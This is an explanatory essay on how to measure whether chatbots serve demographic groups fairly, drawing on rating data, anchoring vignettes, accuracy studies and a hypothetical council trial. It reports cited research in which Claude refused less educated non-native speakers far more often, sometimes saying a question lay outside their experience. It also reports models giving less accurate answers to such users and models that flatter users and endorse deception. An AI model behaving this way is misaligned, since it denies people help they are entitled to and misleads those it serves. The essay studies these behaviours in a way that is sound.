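
### Ratings and choices in PRISM

The simplest addition is a rating for each answer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants type a prompt, read answers from up to four of 21 models, and rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The website recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The highest-scoring answer counted as the participant's choice, so the same data contain both ratings and choices.

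The researchers used these data to study what happens when a few people pick a model for everyone. They drew representative samples of 10 to 100 US participants, as well as samples of 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Each sample picked its favourite model. They then measured how well that model suited the whole US sample and the people left out, such as non-white participants, using its average rating and how often people chose it when it was on offer.

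Smaller samples were more likely to lead to a model that suited the population badly, and samples of men led to worse choices than representative samples of the same size. Samples of white people seemed to lead to slightly better choices than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse choices for non-white participants. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three others.

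Ratings and choices gave similar results. A choice doesn't depend on how someone uses the slider, so slider habits probably don't explain why some samples led to better models being picked. But every comparison was between different ways of picking a model for the same population. The results therefore don't show whether an average rating of 70 in one group and 60 in another means that the first group gets better answers. Choices can't show this either, because they record only which answer a person preferred.

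Kirk and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by imagining two participants, one who gives high scores throughout and one who gives low scores. The second may be a harsh rater, or may come from a community that all the models serve badly. The PRISM data can't separate these explanations. Adjusting everyone's scores to the same average would remove the effect of harshness, but also any sign that the models serve some people worse.

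In 40 cases where different participants rated identical answers to identical prompts, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. In 44 cases where one person rated the same answer more than once, the average difference was only 6 points. Eight people who typed "hello" and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores from 21 to 100. The greeting is unlikely to have been nearly five times as useful to one person as to another, so differences in how people use the slider must explain much of the spread.

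Differences between individuals largely average out in big groups. With a spread like this and 200 people in each group, the gap between two average ratings has a margin of error of about 6 points. Adding more people does not remove the effect of a rating habit that most members of a group share. The average scores of PRISM's demographic groups differed little, but a group that rates harshly and gets good answers can have the same average as one that rates generously and gets poor answers.

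### Anchoring vignettes

Health researchers have evidence that rating habits vary between groups. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* compared self-ratings of mobility and cognition with objective measures for people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. People differed in how they used the rating scale as well as in their health.

*Anchoring vignettes* are fixed examples that everyone rates alongside their own situation. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, a study of refugees, applied them to health care. Respondents rated their last visit to a doctor and some invented visits, including one with a wait of several hours. If someone calls that wait "moderate", their rating of "good" for their own visit is weaker evidence of good care than the same rating from a stricter person.

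A chatbot evaluator could ask everyone to rate the same three example answers, one poor, one middling and one good. The evaluator could then convert each user's rating of an answer to their own prompt into a position relative to their own ratings of the examples, from 1 (below the poor example) through 4 (equal to the middling one) to 7 (above the good one). *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* applied the same seven positions to personality questionnaires. The table shows how the method works for two invented users.

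| User | Poor example | Middling example | Good example | Answer to own prompt | Adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rater | 10 | 30 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| Generous rater | 45 | 65 | 90 | 60 | 3 |

The harsh rater gave the lower score but got the better answer, judged against the examples. The adjusted ratings only rank answers, so the difference between 3 and 5 doesn't measure how much more the better answer helped. Some people will also rate two examples equally or put them in the wrong order, which makes their adjusted ratings harder to determine.

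*Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults* states the two assumptions behind the method. *Response consistency* means that people judge the examples by the same standard they use for their own situation. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands the level shown in an example the same way.

Vignette equivalence could easily fail for chatbots. Suppose members of group h read English slowly, so dense English answers are less useful to them. They will give low ratings to both the examples and the answers to their own prompts. An evaluator who adjusts for the example ratings will mistake the low ratings for harshness and remove the gap they wanted to measure.

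In the eight-country study, both assumptions failed between countries because of differences in age, sex and education. Vignette equivalence did hold within some individual countries, mainly in Africa. The assumptions can also conflict. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* notes that a detailed description helps everyone imagine the same patient, but can make it harder for them to identify with that patient and apply their own standard. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tried pictures instead of written descriptions. Chatbot evaluators have an easier task because they can show people a real answer instead of describing one, although it will be an answer to somebody else's question.

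### Giving each group a zero

Another approach adds a fixed option to the comparison, such as getting no answer at all. Orme's calibration questions do a similar job in market research. If we write 0 for no answer, the log-odds that a member of group g prefers m's answer to none are

L_g(m,0) = β_g × (u_g(m) − u_g(0))

Zero on each group's scale now represents no answer, so a model scores above zero only if its answers are better than none. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, evaluators need to compare only one model's answers with no answer, because ordinary comparisons between models give the distances from that model to the others.

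The zero, like any reference model, may still lie at a different level of welfare in each group. If more people in g than in h know a lawyer or doctor they can ask, going without an answer harms them less, so m may beat no answer more often in h even when both groups end up equally well off. The consistency parameter β may also differ between groups.

Evaluators can instead ask whether an answer is good enough to use. The result is easy to understand without a theory of utility. For example, members of g might get a usable answer 80% of the time and members of h 60%. But people's standards vary. A professional translator may reject a translation that a tourist would use, and people who are used to poor answers may accept one that others would reject.

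A third fixed option is money. Suppose users choose between keeping an answer and receiving a small payment, and the evaluator varies the amount. The typical member of g might be indifferent at 80 pence and the typical member of h at 40 pence. These amounts are in the same unit, and they don't depend on how consistently each group chooses, because random mistakes don't move the point of indifference. However, 40 pence may matter as much to a poor user as 80 pence does to a richer one, so equal sums don't necessarily mean equal benefits.

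Arena's "both are bad" button worked roughly as a fixed option, but Kirk and colleagues counted votes for it as ordinary ties when they compared Arena's model rankings with PRISM's.

### Accuracy for different users

Outcome measures check the answers themselves, so users' rating habits don't affect them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each question came after a short biography of the user, which varied in education, English proficiency or country of origin. The questions stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy between users came from the biography.

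On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than when they were given no user biography. On the science questions, the drops were clearest for Claude, and GPT-4's were too small to rule out chance. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. In a further test with less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, accuracy dropped again, except for GPT-4 and Llama 3 on the misconception questions.

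Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than they did without a biography. In some refusals, Claude told users that a question was outside their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. A win rate could miss this problem if both m and r refused members of h more often, because the refusals would tend to produce ties.

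The biographies were partly caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The models tested are also old. More recent studies vary the wording of the question instead of describing the user.

In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of MMLU questions correctly in standard English. When the questions were rewritten in the English of second-language speakers, its accuracy fell to between 68.8% (Arabic speakers) and 73.7% (French speakers). DeepSeek-3.2 had similar drops. Typos in otherwise standard English lowered ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy by only about 5 points, even at the highest rate reported. If the rewriting changed what some questions meant, part of the 12-to-17-point drop reflects altered questions rather than worse service.

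*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that some grammar rules from African American, Indian, Singaporean and other varieties of English lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. One of its comparisons includes only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100%, so rewording them can lower accuracy but not raise it, and small drops in this comparison are weak evidence of bias against a dialect.

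Another paper called *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied writing tasks, which are closer to everyday use. A language model translated real Chinese prompts into several English versions each, with controlled levels of content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. 34 open-weight models answered 5,000 of these prompts, and a language-model judge scored the answers out of five. The judge had a good translation of the original request, so it could check each answer against what the user had wanted.

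The models rarely copied users' spelling or grammar mistakes, but prompts with weaker organisation or vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses. When one aspect of a prompt was rated one point higher on a four-point scale, the answer tended to score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the relationship is linear, going from the bottom to the top of the scale on the most influential aspect corresponds to a gain of about 0.42 points, the same as making the model a hundred times larger.

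The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human scores, and a language model wrote the less fluent prompts. When Zhou, Lin and Jurgens compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers, so not every aspect of fluency helps. A prompt with a low content score may also contain less information. But if people in h find it harder to explain in English what they need, the worse answers put them at a real disadvantage, whatever the cause.

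### The same prompt under different names

The test of first names by Eloundou and colleagues covers a narrower question than these studies. They found no significant differences in quality when GPT-4o scored GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity.

To measure stereotyping, the researchers had GPT-4o examine pairs of answers without labels showing which name had produced which. Suppose a prompt asks for a project idea and the model suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the name. A quarter of pairs will then match a gender stereotype by chance, and a quarter will reverse it. The researchers therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the matching ones, which gives zero in this example.

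The overall rate of stereotypes was very low, but it varied somewhat between tasks. Stories had the highest rates, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on them. The ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes but only 0.34 for differences between Hispanic and white names, so a low rate is less reassuring for Hispanic names than for gender.

These results don't contradict the studies of biographies and second-language English. A first name reveals much less than a biography, and ChatGPT's instructions described a user's profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests. Eloundou and colleagues point out that the test also keeps the prompt the same, so it leaves out differences in how people write and what they ask about. A model that ignored names entirely could therefore still serve second-language speakers worse.

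OpenAI still uses a version of the test, which now has over 600 prompts chosen because they produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as the two previous models or slightly better. This version of the test measures harmful stereotypes about men and women, so it can't show whether the two groups get equally good answers. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) extends the approach to age and nationality. Its prompts state the user's age, gender and nationality, which gives eight versions of each request for advice.

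### When people prefer answers that serve them worse

People can prefer less accurate answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when a user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, sycophantic models made people less inclined to act for the good of others. In one of the experiments, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers higher, as people did in PRISM-X. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

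These average effects don't show whether flattery harms some groups more than others, which could happen even if every group likes it equally. Suppose a flattering model wins 60% of comparisons with a frank one in both g and h. If people in g usually check advice with a colleague and people in h have nobody to ask, bad advice will harm h more. If only g likes flattery, the flattering model will have a higher win rate in g, and an evaluator might conclude that the model favours g, even though it misleads g most.

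Finding such a difference takes a large experiment. An experiment with 1,604 people, split evenly between two groups and between a flattering and a frank model, has an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.14 standard deviations. It has the same chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' effects only if those effects differ by 0.28 standard deviations.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on preference ratings may learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated, because raters who know little about a topic probably give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe. Their experiments didn't test this hypothesis about the cause of the accuracy gaps.

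Outcome measures also have a weakness, because someone other than the user decides what counts as a good result. A user may value a kind answer for its own sake, or want to understand a problem more than to solve it quickly. An evaluator who records only whether the problem was solved will miss those benefits.

### A study that combines the measures

Suppose a city council plans to replace its advice chatbot, r, with a new one, m. It wants to know how the change will affect residents whose first language is English (group g) and residents who speak English as a second language (group h). It recruits 1,500 people from each group.

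1. Everyone gets the same task, such as working out what housing support a fictional family can claim. A third of each group uses m, a third uses r and a third has no chatbot, at random. People with a chatbot write their own prompts.
2. An official who doesn't know who did the task, or with which chatbot, checks whether the result is correct.
3. Each participant then asks a question of their own, sees the answers from m and r in random order without the models' names, and picks the better one or declares a tie.
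4. The participant also says whether each answer is good enough to use.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | Group g | Group h |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of m against r | 70% | 55% |
| r's answers good enough to use | 80% | 50% |
| m's answers good enough to use | 85% | 65% |
| Task correct without a chatbot | 50% | 40% |
| Task correct with r | 70% | 50% |
| Task correct with m | 75% | 65% |

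Both groups prefer m. Switching from r to m raises the success rate by 15 points in h and 5 in g. With 500 people in each condition, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 8 points, so h probably gains more on this task, even though m's win rate is higher in g. The share of usable answers also rises more in h. The win rate in h may be modest because r's wrong answers sound as convincing as m's correct ones.

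With m, the success rate is still 10 points lower in h than in g, with a margin of error of about 6 points. m adds 25 points in both groups, so the gap is the same as it is without a chatbot. The council could call m fair because it helps both groups equally, or unfair because h still makes more mistakes. The study's figures are consistent with both views, so the council has to decide whether its chatbot should make up for a disadvantage residents already had.

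A correct result may also be worth more to people in group h if they are more likely to need housing support. The gap between the groups could differ on other tasks, so the council should include several that matter to both. The table shows what each part of the study can show about the three fairness questions.

| Part of the study | Preference: does the group prefer m to r? | Gain: which group gains more from m? | Level: does m serve both groups equally well? |
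|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between m and r | Yes, directly | No | No |
| Whether answers are good enough to use | Only indirectly | Yes, if both groups apply the same standard | Yes, if both groups apply the same standard |
| Success on the shared task | No | Yes, for that task, if success is worth the same to both | Yes, for that task, if success is worth the same to both |
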